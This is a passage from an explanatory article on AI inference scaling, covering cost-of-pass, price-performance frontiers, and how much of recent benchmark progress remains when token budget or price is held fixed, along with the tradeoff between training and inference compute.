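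The measure shows where long reasoning is worth its price. Erol and colleagues calculated the cost of a solved AIME problem for models released between May 2024 and early 2025, with a human expert taking over wherever that was cheaper. A solved problem cost $14.01 with GPT-4o and $2.03 with the reasoning model o3-mini. For two-digit addition, which every model did well, o1 cost about 400 times as much as Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model.

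The formula assumes that the attempts are independent and that someone can recognise a failure at no cost. The 50-cent model produces 19 wrong answers on average for each right one. If it costs $1 to check an answer, the two models come out at

($2 + $1) / 0.4 = $7.50 and ($0.50 + $1) / 0.05 = $30

so the gap grows from a factor of two to a factor of four. Erol and colleagues leave checking costs out of their main results, though one can add them to the cost of an attempt as above.

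An average score can also be misleading. A model that scores 40% on a benchmark might have a 40% chance of solving each problem, or it might always solve 40% of the problems and never solve the rest. In the second case, each solvable problem costs $2, and retrying won't solve the others. Cost-of-pass is therefore calculated separately for each problem, and it is infinite for problems the model never solves.

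Retries help more when the model finds out that it was wrong. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit answers repeatedly on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert questions, without using tools. Retries added 25 points when the models were told whether each answer was correct, and 9 points when they were not. On TerminalBench, where models can run their work and see the result, this feedback made no significant difference.

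Assuming that answers can be checked for free can make guessing look like the best strategy on multiple-choice questions. Erol and colleagues had Llama-3.1-8B choose random answers to difficult science questions with four options. A guess costs almost nothing and is right a quarter of the time, so the cost-of-pass was about $0.0002, compared with $8.07 for the best entry that didn't guess. But a user who can't tell which guesses are right gains nothing from them. One remedy is to require several correct answers in a row, since a guesser gets five in a row only about once in a thousand tries.

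Cost-of-pass also leaves out the value of a more reliable answer when the user can't check it. In the paper's tests, majority voting with three or four attempts brought no benefit on any of six datasets. This follows from the formula. Three attempts cost three times as much, so a vote lowers the cost-of-pass only if it more than triples the chance of success. It can't do that, because a vote can be right only if at least one attempt is, and the chance of that is at most three times the chance for a single attempt. If checking is free, retrying is better than voting. But if a user needs one answer and can't check it, paying three times as much to raise the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 95% may still be sensible.

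### From leaderboards to curves

Most leaderboards rank entries by score and ignore what they cost. *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024) warns that pursuing accuracy alone can lead to unlimited costs. One of its examples is AlphaCode, a system for programming contests, whose accuracy rose from close to zero with a single attempt to over 15% with 1,000 retries and over 30% with a million. The second increase roughly doubled accuracy but took 1,000 times as many retries. As long as another retry adds a little accuracy, a team can climb the leaderboard by spending more, without any new idea.

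Kapoor and colleagues tested three published agents on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems. The agents used methods such as having a model reflect on its mistakes before trying again. None was significantly more accurate than a simple procedure that called a model up to five times, with a little more randomness each time, until the program passed the sample tests. Two of the agents cost over 50% more than this procedure, and the third cost over 50 times as much. Many researchers had believed that reflection and similar methods explained the agents' gains, but the test found little evidence of this. Such methods may still help on harder problems. Researchers therefore have reason to compare costs even when they can afford the more expensive agent, because otherwise they can't tell whether a gain came from a better method or from more retries.

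*Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), which records cost along with accuracy, found that one agent entry cost nine times as much as another, although their accuracy differed by only two percentage points.

On a chart of accuracy against cost, the price-performance frontier is the set of agents that no other agent beats on both. Kapoor and colleagues also count mixtures of agents. Suppose agent A scores 60% at $1 per task, agent B scores 80% at $100, and a new agent scores 65% at $60. Neither A nor B beats the new agent on both accuracy and cost, but sending half of the tasks to each would score 70% at an average of $50.50 per task, so the new agent isn't on the frontier.

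In the 2026 conference talk *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, OpenAI's Noam Brown proposes that evaluators publish curves of performance against compute, because single scores hide trends in capability and safety. In slides for the Stanford course, Brown uses GPT-5.5 as an example and calls plotting score against compute or time "the right way to eval".

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5* reports that GPT-5.5 scored 81.8% on CyberGym, a hacking benchmark, and that its predecessor, GPT-5.4, scored 79.0%. These scores are compatible with three very different kinds of progress. GPT-5.5 might be slightly better at every budget. Both models might be close to the same plateau, with GPT-5.5 getting there on far fewer tokens. Or GPT-5.5 might still be improving at a budget where GPT-5.4 has stopped. OpenAI does say that GPT-5.5 often needs fewer tokens.

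In the same table, an older model overtakes a newer one by using more compute. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% and GPT-5.4 scored 27.1%. GPT-5.4 Pro, a version of GPT-5.4 that uses more compute, scored 38.0%.

Models can also rank differently depending on whether spending is measured in tokens, dollars or time. GPT-5.5 launched at twice GPT-5.4's price per token, according to AI News' *GPT-5.5 is OpenAI's most capable agentic AI model yet*, so it is cheaper only on tasks where it uses less than half as many tokens. On the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.1 was on the frontier of accuracy and tokens for three of eight benchmarks, but on the frontier of accuracy and dollars for only one. Running ten attempts in parallel costs ten times as much as running one, but the user waits hardly any longer.

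Kapoor and colleagues think the best unit of cost depends on the purpose. Researchers comparing methods have good reason not to measure cost in dollars, because prices change and a large company may have lower costs due to its size. A business choosing a model needs dollar costs, and other measures can mislead it. For example, Mistral compared models by the number of parameters active for each token, which made its Mixtral 8x7B seem to cost about as much as Llama 2 13B, but one provider charged twice as much for it. Kapoor and colleagues recommend publishing token counts alongside dollar costs so readers can recalculate the cost when prices change.

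Brown is especially concerned about tests for dangerous abilities. According to Brown's slides, such tests typically cost less than $100, while a government could easily spend $10 million on inference, more than 100,000 times as much. Evaluators can extrapolate from a curve, but it may bend over so wide a range of spending. Brown acknowledges that the only certain way to find out what a model will do after a month of work is to run it for a month. AISI is working on ways to predict the results of expensive runs from cheap ones and treats this as an open problem.

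Testers can save money by recording a model's progress during one long run, rather than starting a new run for every budget. METR cautions that the two methods may give different curves. A model told that its budget is small can use a quicker approach, as a person would if given a day for a job instead of a week.

### How the score scale changes the gap

Even when two models spend the same amount, the gap between them depends on the scale of the score. Suppose the earlier model, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, has a perfect checker. A user who can afford 100 attempts scores nearly 37 percentage points lower than one who can afford 1,000. If attempts become ten times cheaper, the same users can afford 1,000 and 10,000 attempts, and the gap shrinks to less than 0.01 points.

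The same results can also be measured in orders of magnitude of error, log₁₀(1/ε), where ε is the chance of failure. On this scale, a failure rate of 10% counts as 1, a rate of 1% as 2, and a rate of 0.1% as 3. The gap between the users grows from about 4 to about 39 when the price falls, even though it shrinks on the other scale.

Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, work out when this happens. They compare a frontier model with a cheaper one, both of which benefit from better hardware and algorithms, while only the frontier developer also keeps spending more. After *t* years the cheaper model has effective compute of aᵗC₀ and the frontier model bᵗC₀, with b > a > 1. Let P be performance as a function of compute. The paper calls a metric "meek" if the gap disappears in the long run, that is, if

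P(bᵗC₀) − P(aᵗC₀) → 0 as t → ∞

and "mighty" if it doesn't. Any metric with an upper limit is meek, provided that more compute never lowers performance, because both models approach the same highest value. A metric without a limit is meek only if it grows more slowly than log log C, which is very slow indeed. If performance rises with log C, for instance, the gap is t × (log b − log a) and widens every year. The argument was written for training compute, but it applies equally to inference budgets that grow at different rates.

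Percentage correct can't exceed 100, so this reasoning implies that low-compute models will eventually catch up on any fixed benchmark if their compute keeps growing and more compute never makes them worse. Converging benchmark scores alone are therefore weak evidence that the models are becoming equally useful.

The right scale for a task depends on what people want from it. Suppose one model makes a mistake on 1% of steps and another on 0.1%, and a task fails if any step goes wrong. On ten-step tasks, they succeed about 90% and 99% of the time, but the longest tasks they can complete half the time are 69 and 693 steps. Fogelson and colleagues describe two software engineers with different needs. One checks the code at regular intervals and sees less and less difference between the models, while the other wants to hand over the longest possible job and keeps gaining from the more expensive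 one.

The essay *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* argues that every scale for AI capability is distorted in some way. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test isn't 50% better at mathematics than someone who scores 4. Elo ratings, which chess players use, predict who will win but don't measure ability at anything else.

The gap between models that use more compute and those that use less may close even on a scale with no upper limit. In some games, according to Fogelson and colleagues, extra compute during play eventually stopped improving a program's rating, although the rating has no maximum. On a scale with an upper limit, the gap can widen at first and may take a long time to close.

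The scale also affects whether extra spending seems to have diminishing returns. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, each additional attempt raises the overall success percentage by less than the one before. But each attempt also removes 1% of the remaining chance of failure, so a score that counts orders of magnitude of error reduction rises in proportion to spending. Where a single failure would be very expensive, the spending that barely raises the success percentage may be the most worthwhile.

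## How much of the recent gain remains when spending is held fixed?

Newer models usually score higher than older ones, and they also tend to spend more on each task. Capability curves let researchers divide this gain into the part that remains at the older model's level of spending and the part that comes from spending more. Researchers have tried to estimate the first part by comparing a pair of related models, by adjusting benchmark results for price, and by giving successive models the same number of tokens. Their estimates range from less than a tenth of the gain to all of it.

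### Dividing the gain between two Claude models

In October 2025, Ord compared two Anthropic models using test results from the research organisation Epoch AI. The newer one, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, is a reasoning model with an adjustable limit on how long it thinks. The older one is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which many users call Sonnet 3.6. Ord assumed that Anthropic had made Sonnet 3.7 by training Sonnet 3.6 further with RL.

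Epoch AI had tested Sonnet 3.7 with several token limits, so Ord could plot its score against the number of tokens it wrote. With tokens on a logarithmic axis, the points lie close to a straight line. Sonnet 3.6 is a single point a little below that line. The vertical distance from that point to the line is Sonnet 3.7's gain when it writes the same number of tokens as Sonnet 3.6. The rest of its gain comes from longer reasoning, which moves it further along the line.

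Let *B* be Sonnet 3.6's score and T₀ the number of tokens it wrote. Let f(T) be Sonnet 3.7's score when it writes *T* tokens, and T₁ the number it writes at its highest setting. Then

f(T₁) − B = [f(T₀) − B] + [f(T₁) − f(T₀)]

The left side is the total gain. Ord calls the first bracket the RL boost and the second the inference-scaling boost. The results for three benchmarks, in percentage points, were:

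| Benchmark | Gain with the same number of tokens | Gain from more tokens | Share of gain from more tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 (hard school competition problems) | 6 | 28 | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (advanced science questions) | 9 | 15 | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (a practice version of the AIME) | 4 | 45 | 92% |

A customer who switched to Sonnet 3.7 but used the same number of tokens as before would therefore have got 8% of the improvement on the mock AIME, 18% on MATH level 5 and a little over a third on GPQA Diamond. The full improvement required up to 30 times as many tokens on MATH level 5 and more than ten times as many on GPQA Diamond.

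The 92% figure comes partly from fitting a straight line. Sonnet 3.6 scored close to zero on the mock AIME, and scores can't be negative, so the true curve must flatten near zero. Ord acknowledges that an S-shaped curve would probably fit better, but found that with any such curve, the gain from more tokens was still much larger than the other gain.

### Why Epoch AI found a more even split

Two months earlier, Anson Ho and Arden Berg had studied the same two models in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models*. They attributed about half of the improvement to training and about half to longer reasoning.

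Ho and Berg measured the gain in compute rather than percentage points. Their "compute-equivalent gain" is how much more pretraining compute the older model would have needed to match the newer one. To estimate it, they fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for a family of models, then read off the compute that corresponded to the reasoning model's score. On GPQA Diamond, o1 scored as well as they would expect from a model like GPT-4o with about nine times the training compute. OpenAI had probably used less than 20% more compute to train o1 than GPT-4o.

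For Sonnet 3.7, the estimates of the gain ranged from 1 to 100 times, centered on about 10. Ho and Berg then compared the gain with extended thinking turned off and turned on. The "half" in their result refers to half of the orders of magnitude, so if the total gain is a factor of 10, training and longer reasoning each contribute a factor of about 3.2 (3.2 × 3.2 ≈ 10).

The two studies also differ in how they separate training gains from inference gains. Sonnet 3.7 writes two to three times as many tokens as Sonnet 3.6 even with extended thinking turned off. Epoch AI attributes all of the model's gain in that mode to training, while Ord attributes the effect of the extra tokens to inference scaling.

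This difference alone explains much of the disagreement. On MATH level 5, 28 points for a 30-fold increase in tokens comes to about 19 points for each tenfold increase. At that rate, writing two to three times as many tokens would add 6 to 9 points. If those points are credited to training, training's share rises from 6 of the 34 points to between 12 and 15, or between a third and just under half of the gain.

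Ord's dividing line suits a question about cost better, because customers pay for both hidden and visible tokens. Epoch AI's estimate is also quite uncertain, as Ho and Berg stress. They had few models to fit the curve to, some models may have seen the test questions during training, and their method doesn't account for other improvements in how companies train models.

Reasoning models did better than their non-reasoning counterparts on about 90% of the benchmarks for which Epoch AI had suitable pairs of models, but they gained very little at guessing where a photograph was taken or at writing fiction. Ord's three benchmarks all come from mathematics and science, where long reasoning helps most, so they probably overstate how much of the gain on other kinds of task came from using more tokens.

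### What one pair of models can't settle

It isn't certain that Sonnet 3.6 was the starting point for Sonnet 3.7. Ho and Berg inferred this because Anthropic described Sonnet 3.7 without extended thinking as an upgrade of Sonnet 3.6. If Anthropic also made improvements unrelated to RL, those improvements account for some of the gain at the same number of tokens, and RL contributed even less than Ord estimated. This uncertainty doesn't affect how much a customer gains at fixed spending.

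A more serious problem is that the split depends on the order of the two steps. Ord first gives the model its new training and then lets it write more. One could instead start by letting the old model write more. With g(T) for Sonnet 3.6's score when it writes *T* tokens, the same total gain becomes

f(T₁) − B = [g(T₁) − B] + [f(T₁) − g(T₁)]

Now the first bracket is the gain from more tokens and the second is the gain from training. Nobody has measured g(T₁). If the old model scored no higher with 30 times as many tokens, g(T₁) would equal *B*, longer reasoning would contribute nothing on its own, and all 34 points on MATH level 5 would be attributed to training. Averaging the two orders would then give training 20 points and longer reasoning 14.

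Sonnet 3.6 could probably have gained something from extra tokens, for instance by voting among several attempts, though such methods soon stopped helping in the experiments by Brown and colleagues. In the reversed order, training's contribution therefore lies between Ord's 6 points and the full 34, probably closer to 34. Most of the gain required both the training and the tokens.

Both orders compare the models at fixed spending, but at different levels. Sonnet 3.7 is 6 points better than Sonnet 3.6 at the number of tokens Sonnet 3.6 used, and may be more than 30 points better at 30 times as many. A customer who can't pay more than in 2024 gets the 6 points. The improvement is far greater for someone who could always afford the larger budget but had no model that could use it.

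Ord thought it even more important to compare successive generations of reasoning models, since all of them can use long chains of thought. Outsiders would have trouble isolating the effect of RL, because each new public model also has other improvements. But they can measure how much better the new model is for the same money or number of tokens.

### Adjusting benchmark results for price

*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2026) measures how fast the whole field improves at a given price. The MIT researchers combined Epoch AI's test results with prices from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website, covering April 2024 to November 2025. They multiplied the lowest price any provider charged for each model by the number of tokens the model had used on the benchmark.

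The resulting data contain 138 observations of 93 models for GPQA Diamond, but only 21 observations of 19 models for SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. Each change in a model's price adds another observation, and a model with several reasoning settings counts as several models.

They then fitted two equations to the same data:

logit(score) = α + β × t + error

logit(score) = α + β′ × t + γ × log(price) + error

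Here *t* is time in years and price is the cost of running the benchmark. The logit of a score *s* is ln(s / (1 − s)), a scale on which benchmark scores can keep rising steadily as they approach 100%. In the first equation, β is the rate at which scores rise over time, ignoring price, and in the second, β′ is the rate among models at the same price. The gap between β and β′ is the part of the trend that coincided with higher prices.

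For the main analysis, Gundlach and colleagues kept only the models that were on the price-performance frontier when they appeared. On GPQA Diamond, their yearly trend falls from 1.30 to 0.68 on the logit scale when the equation includes price, so about half of the improvement on that scale remains at a fixed price. A score that starts at 50% would reach 79% after a year at the first rate and 66% at the second.

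The researchers repeated the exercise on all models in the data and on the few that set a new record when they appeared. The last column below shows the trend at fixed price divided by the ordinary trend.

| Benchmark | Models included | Observations | Yearly trend | Yearly trend at fixed price | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Price-performance frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 | 52% |
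| GPQA Diamond | All | 138 | 0.96 | 0.59 | 61% |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setters | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 100% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Price-performance frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 | 81% |
| SWE-bench Verified | All | 21 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 98% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setters | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 | 77% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | Price-performance frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 | 85% |
| OTIS Mock AIME | All | 109 | 2.60 | 2.00 | 77% |
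| OTIS Mock AIME | Record-setters | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 | 132% |

On the mock AIME and SWE-bench Verified, most of the trend remains. One might conclude that spending more doesn't help much on these benchmarks, but the fitted equations imply the opposite. When one adds a variable to a regression of this kind,

β − β′ = γ × (yearly rise in log(price) within the sample)

so the trend falls a lot only if expensive models score higher and models also become more expensive over time. Among models on the price-performance frontier, γ is 0.57 for GPQA Diamond and 1.5 for the mock AIME. Spending more therefore went along with a larger gain on the mock AIME. But dividing the fall in the trend by γ gives a yearly price rise of 1.09 for GPQA Diamond and only about 0.27 for the mock AIME. The best-value models for mathematics improved very fast without becoming much more expensive.

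Gundlach and colleagues suggest that RL may explain this, because it improved models' performance in mathematics and programming without directly raising the cost of inference. If RL works mainly by making long reasoning useful, as Ord believes, cheaper tokens must have offset much of the cost of the extra length.

Gundlach and colleagues got similar results with a simpler method, tracking the best score under each of a series of price limits. On GPQA Diamond, progress levelled off when the budget was limited. On the mock AIME, a model that cost $0.10 to run could match the score a $1.00 model had reached about three months earlier.

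### Was half of the progress bought?

The seven record-setting models don't support reading the GPQA result as evidence that AI companies got half of their progress by spending more on each answer. Their trend is 1.00 with or without the price control, and γ is close to zero, so the records that cost more weren't higher than their dates alone would predict.

Seven observations are too few to show that price played no role. Each record must also be higher than the last, so the scores rise in a nearly straight line almost by construction, which leaves little variation for price to explain. For the five record-setters on the mock AIME, the equation implies that higher prices go with lower scores and that progress would have been faster at a fixed price, which shows how unreliable such small samples are. Still, there is no direct evidence that the figure of one half applies to the most capable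 models.

Gundlach and colleagues also report that, on GPQA Diamond, the record-setters improved 48% faster than the price-adjusted frontier models. This compares a rate of 1.00 for the record-setters with 0.68 for the frontier models, so part of the difference may come from the choice of models rather than from the price control. Controlling for price lowers the rate from 1.30 to 0.68 among the frontier models but leaves it at 1.00 among the record-setters.

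Most of the models behind the main result were very cheap, with a median cost of $0.08 for one run through all of GPQA Diamond. The estimate of one half therefore describes inexpensive models better than the leading systems, whose costs were rising quickly.

Higher prices also don't always mean longer reasoning. A company may charge more because the model is larger, and so owes part of its ability to pretraining, or because customers will pay more for a better model. In both cases, controlling for price removes some real improvement from the trend. But it also overstates improvement when tokens get cheaper. A model can then write more tokens for the same money, so some of the progress at a fixed price comes from better chips and competition between providers, and the models may have used more computation than before.

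In these data, the best-value models improved about half as fast at a given price as they did overall on one of three benchmarks between April 2024 and November 2025. On the other two, they improved almost as fast at a given price as overall, although the 13 observations for SWE-bench Verified are too few to say much about it.

### Newer models with the same number of tokens

McFadyen and colleagues avoided the problem of prices by giving old and new models the same number of tokens. Their main experiment covered Anthropic's Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5, 5.2 and 5.4, released between May 2025 and March 2026. All six could reason at length, so the experiment comes close to the comparison between generations that Ord asked for.

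Every model had the same tools, instructions and limits. Each made ten attempts at each task and was told whether its answers were right in only five of them. The limit was between 5 and 30 million tokens per attempt, depending on the benchmark. When the record of its work grew too long, the model replaced the earlier part with a summary. The comparison also includes earlier results from two hacking tests, which had limits of 50 and 100 million tokens and used a partly different set of models.

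The gain from exceeding the usual token budget varied widely. On FrontierMath, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens added 11.7 percentage points on average. On Humanity's Last Exam, raising it from 64,000 to 5 million added 11.9 points. Scores on SWE-Bench Pro, a newer test of software repair, rose only 0.3 points between 16 million and 30 million tokens, but the usual limit was already high and the increase was less than twofold. HealthBench scores rose just as little when the limit increased more than 600-fold. The FrontierMath figure is the least certain because the test had only 12 problems, each worth more than 8 points.

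These gains come from giving the same models a larger budget. To find out what changed between generations, McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two attempts solved it, which excludes most lucky successes. From the oldest model to the newest, the estimated share of tasks within reach rose by 63 percentage points on FrontierMath, 49 on the hacking tasks, 25 on TerminalBench, 19 on Humanity's Last Exam, 10 on HealthBench and 4 on SWE-Bench Pro. These estimates are for tasks of average difficulty.

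The older models had the same token budget, so none of these increases came from a larger one. Most of the progress therefore remained when tokens were held fixed. Efficiency had improved less consistently than reach and reliability, so the newer models had mainly become able to do things that the older ones couldn't do with the same budget.

Another part of the experiment suggests that newer models have become better at working on a problem for a long time, not just at making use of many guesses. The researchers compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, counting the short attempts as a success if any of them was right. On all five main benchmarks, newer models tended to gain less from the short attempts than older models did. On FrontierMath, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6 did better with one long attempt.

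They also tended to solve their first tasks with fewer tokens, although the evidence is weak because there were so few models. But according to AISI, newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10% to 30% of tasks, depending on the test.

The study ran the models in one fairly simple way, and a method designed to get the most out of the older models might have narrowed the gap. But results from many other tests point in the same direction. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026), a fellowship project at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, found that the best models of successive half-years scored higher at the same number of tokens.

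### A trend measured at two budgets

Hacking tasks provide a longer record of progress under a fixed token limit. AISI tracks models' time horizons, meaning the length of task they can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a human expert would need. Its tests require an 80% success rate and allow at most 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Under these conditions, Claude Sonnet 4.5's time horizon was 16 minutes.

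From late 2024 to February 2026, the time horizon of the best models doubled every 4.7 months with no increase in the token limit, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. That is nearly a sixfold increase per year. Leaving out any one model still gives a doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. In November 2025, however, AISI had estimated 8 months, so these estimates can change quickly as new models arrive.

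Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than the trend predicted, while still limited to 2.5 million tokens. Mythos Preview completed all six tasks that would take an expert eight hours or more, on every attempt. The tests were too easy to measure its time horizon precisely, and without the token limit AISI could not have calculated one at all.

A fixed token limit doesn't fully fix spending, because a model may stop before reaching it. AISI observed that models released before November 2025 often stopped making progress early, whatever their limit. Newer models may therefore use more of the 2.5 million tokens, which may explain part of the sixfold yearly increase.

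The choice of token limit also affects the measured speed of progress. For models released in the year before its analysis, AISI found a 60% difference between the trends at 2.5 million and 50 million tokens. A time horizon that doubles every five months grows about fivefold in a year. If the trend were 60% steeper, the horizon would double about every three months and grow about 14-fold in a year.

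Both trends hold the budget fixed, and progress is faster at the higher budget. Newer models gain more from additional tokens, so their lead over older models grows with the budget. A comparison at a low budget misses this part of the improvement. Comparing an old model at 2.5 million tokens with a new one at 50 million would mix the improvement in the model with the effect of a 20-fold larger budget.

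For the best models in AISI's analysis, raising the token limit from 2.5 million to 50 million lengthened the time horizon from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. If the time horizon doubles every 4.7 months, a sevenfold increase takes about 13 months. Raising the limit 20-fold therefore lengthened the time horizon about as much as a year of progress at the lower limit.

### Fixed tokens are not fixed dollars

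AISI's runs were cheaper than their token counts suggest. In AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, an attempt with a limit of 50 million tokens cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. The average is presumably low because agents spend most of their tokens rereading their own history, which is cheap, and because some runs finish early.

The same number of tokens can also cost more with a newer model. GPT-5.5, one of the two models that beat the hacking trend, launched at twice GPT-5.4's price per token. With the same mix of tokens, a run that reached the 2.5 million limit would have cost twice as much. A customer with a fixed budget could have bought only half as many tokens and would have seen a smaller improvement than AISI measured.

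When the price of a token falls, the improvement at fixed cost is larger than the improvement at a fixed number of tokens. If the price halves from one generation to the next, for example, a customer can buy twice as many tokens with the same money. Neither measure holds computation fixed, because a larger model uses more computation per token.

### Reconciling the estimates

The studies conflict most on the mock AIME, for which both used Epoch AI's results. Ord attributed 92% of the gain to longer reasoning, while Gundlach and colleagues found that 85% of the trend remained at a fixed price.

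The two findings are compatible. Ord looked at two models released within a few months of each other and asked what the extra tokens added. Gundlach and colleagues looked at the best-value models over 19 months and asked whether they had become more expensive as they improved. From their estimate of γ, they found, like Ord, that spending more makes a great difference on the mock AIME. But later models could reach high scores at low prices, so the rise in scores over the 19 months required little extra spending. Customers had to pay many times more to get the new ability at once, but they could get much of it for the old price a few months later.

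The timing of the studies probably matters as well. Ord compared a model that answered almost immediately with one that had learned to reason at length, and the number of tokens could rise 30-fold because it started so low. In AISI's main experiment, even the oldest models could already reason at length, and their successors still improved a great deal with the same allowance. This suggests that higher spending accounted for more of the gain when reasoning models first appeared than in the following year. The evidence isn't conclusive, because the studies used different tests and only Gundlach and colleagues held the price fixed.

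A higher cost per task doesn't always mean that a company made progress by spending more on the same work. Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* points out that costs also rise because models take on larger tasks, which would cost more with human workers too.

On the whole, the evidence indicates that recent gains did not come only from spending more on each answer, because newer models beat older ones with the same budget on nearly every benchmark. But the gain was much smaller at the small token budgets that models used in 2024, and on GPQA Diamond the best-value models improved only half as fast at a fixed price. The improvement was largest at budgets of millions of tokens per task, even when the older models got just as many.

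None of these studies identifies what made the newer models better at a fixed budget. The models' developers may have used more pretraining, more RL or better data, and each of these could also change how much a model gains from thinking longer.

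## How far can longer thinking replace more training?

A developer can often reach the same score with either a heavily trained model that answers briefly or a less trained one that reasons at length. By most published estimates, inference compute must rise by a factor of 10 to 100 to make up for a tenfold cut in training compute. This works only over a limited range, because longer reasoning eventually stops improving the answers of a model with too little training.

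### Curves of equal capability

Epoch AI illustrates the tradeoff with a system that uses 10²⁶ arithmetic operations for training and another 10²⁶ for running copies of the model. Its owner can double the output by running twice as many copies, which brings the total to 3 × 10²⁶. The owner could instead double only the training compute. This brings the total to the same amount, and it also doubles the output if the better model gets twice as much done with each unit of running compute.

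If we plot training compute against inference compute and connect the combinations that reach the same score, the curve is roughly L-shaped. Near the corner, a little more of one makes up for a little less of the other, but along the arms, even a huge increase in one makes up for only a tiny reduction in the other.

A formula from Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, shows how such a shape can arise. They model a language model's error on a task as

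error = E + A/Pᵃ + B/Dᵇ + G/kᶜ

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* the number of training tokens and *k* the number of attempts at each problem. The other letters are constants fitted to data. More attempts shrink the last term, but they can't reduce it below zero, and they do nothing about the error that comes from too few parameters or too little training text.

In a simplified version, suppose the error is 1/T + 1/I, where *T* is training and *I* is inference, and a task requires an error of 0.2. With 10 units of training, the task takes 10 units of inference. With 6 units of training it takes 30, and with 5.1 it takes 255. With 5 units or fewer, no amount of inference is enough. Each further cut in training therefore takes more inference per unit to replace, so a single exchange rate describes only part of the curve.

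### Estimates from before reasoning models

Jones (2021) measured the trade-off between training and longer thinking in Hex, a board game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. The programs used AlphaZero, a method in which a neural network guides a search through possible moves. During training, the network learns to predict which move the search will choose, so a better-trained network needs less search to find the same move.

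In these experiments, a program trained with ten times the compute could play equally well using about one-fifteenth of the compute during play. This saving ended once the program was doing the minimum search needed to choose a move. For any one trained network, more search improved playing strength along an S-shaped curve that eventually levelled off.

Two years later, Villalobos and Atkinson compared several techniques, including repeated attempts, chains of reasoning and training a smaller model on more text. They estimated that a developer could save about one order of magnitude of training compute by using one to two orders of magnitude more at inference. They expected that combining techniques would save two or three orders of magnitude at most, because many of them work in similar ways and interfere with each other. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*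 stresses how much the tradeoff varies by technique.

Later writers have relied on these two studies. Forethought's essay gives the rate in reverse, with ten times the inference worth between three and ten times the pretraining. *How Well Does RL Scale?* (Ord, 2025) equates 1,000 times the inference with 100 times the training, which is in the middle of that range, and cites Jones among others. But at Jones's own rate, 100 times the training is worth only 225 (15 × 15) times the inference.

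### The exchange rate in benchmark results

In August 2026, Ruiloba Portilla looked for the same trade-off between training and longer thinking in recent language models, using Artificial Analysis' test results and Epoch AI's estimates of training compute. The analysis covers four benchmarks and groups the models by training compute. It then sorts each group's test runs by the number of tokens they used and averages the ten best scores at each level of token use.

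Models with more training scored higher at every token budget. To reach 70% on GPQA Diamond, models trained with about 10²⁴ operations needed 1.6 million tokens, while those with ten times the training needed 111,300. These counts differ by a factor of 14, or 1.2 orders of magnitude, though Ruiloba Portilla gives the difference as 1.4 orders of magnitude, which would be a factor of 25. On a benchmark of reasoning over long documents, models with a tenth of the training needed about ten times as many tokens.

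A factor of 14 is very close to what Jones found in Hex, but Jones counted compute and Ruiloba Portilla counted tokens, which take less compute in a smaller model. If the less trained model has about a third of the parameters, as the usual training recipe would suggest, 14 times the tokens takes only about 4.4 times the compute.

The data may also make longer thinking look like a better substitute than it is. The models come from different companies and dates, and a model that reaches 70% with little training is probably recent and trained with better methods. Those methods may explain some of the apparent effect of extra tokens. For most closed models, training compute is an outside estimate, and Ruiloba Portilla warns that the errors are large enough to change the exchange rate between training and thinking.

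Scores flattened at high token counts in every half-year period. In most periods, the run that used the most tokens did not score highest. Scores have generally peaked at higher token counts over time, so newer models can benefit from longer reasoning. But the gain per tenfold increase in tokens shows no steady trend. These results cover single runs through a benchmark and leave out what a user could gain from repeated attempts.

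The exchange rate also matters for proposals to regulate AI by the amount of training compute. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has proposed banning training runs above 10²⁴ operations. If offsetting each tenfold reduction in training compute takes 14 times as many tokens, a model at that limit would need about 2,700 times as many tokens to match one trained with 10²⁷ operations. If it takes 25 times as many, the model would need about 16,000 times as many. Ruiloba Portilla doubts that such a model could catch up before its scores levelled off, but recommends that regulators allow for some gain from inference when setting limits.

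### Two models that differ mainly in training

OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b make a cleaner comparison because they were released on the same day. The larger model took nine times as much compute to train. Both use only some of their parameters for each token, 3.6 billion in the smaller model and 5.1 billion in the larger, so generating a token with the larger model takes only about 1.4 times as much compute.

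Ruiloba Portilla compared a larger and a smaller model at low and high reasoning effort. The larger model did better at every token budget, but the value of extra reasoning depended on the task. On SciCode, a test of scientific programming, the larger model gained about five times as much as the smaller one from the same proportional increase in tokens. On tau2-bench, which simulates customer service, the smaller model gained more.

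The larger model generally made better use of extra tokens on harder benchmarks. A plausible reason is that easy tasks leave a well-trained model little room to improve, while a weaker one can still catch up by thinking longer. On hard tasks, the weaker model falls further behind as both think longer, so longer thinking is a poor substitute for a larger model there. Each slope comes from only two effort settings, so the ratios are rough.

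### Saving 90% of a training run

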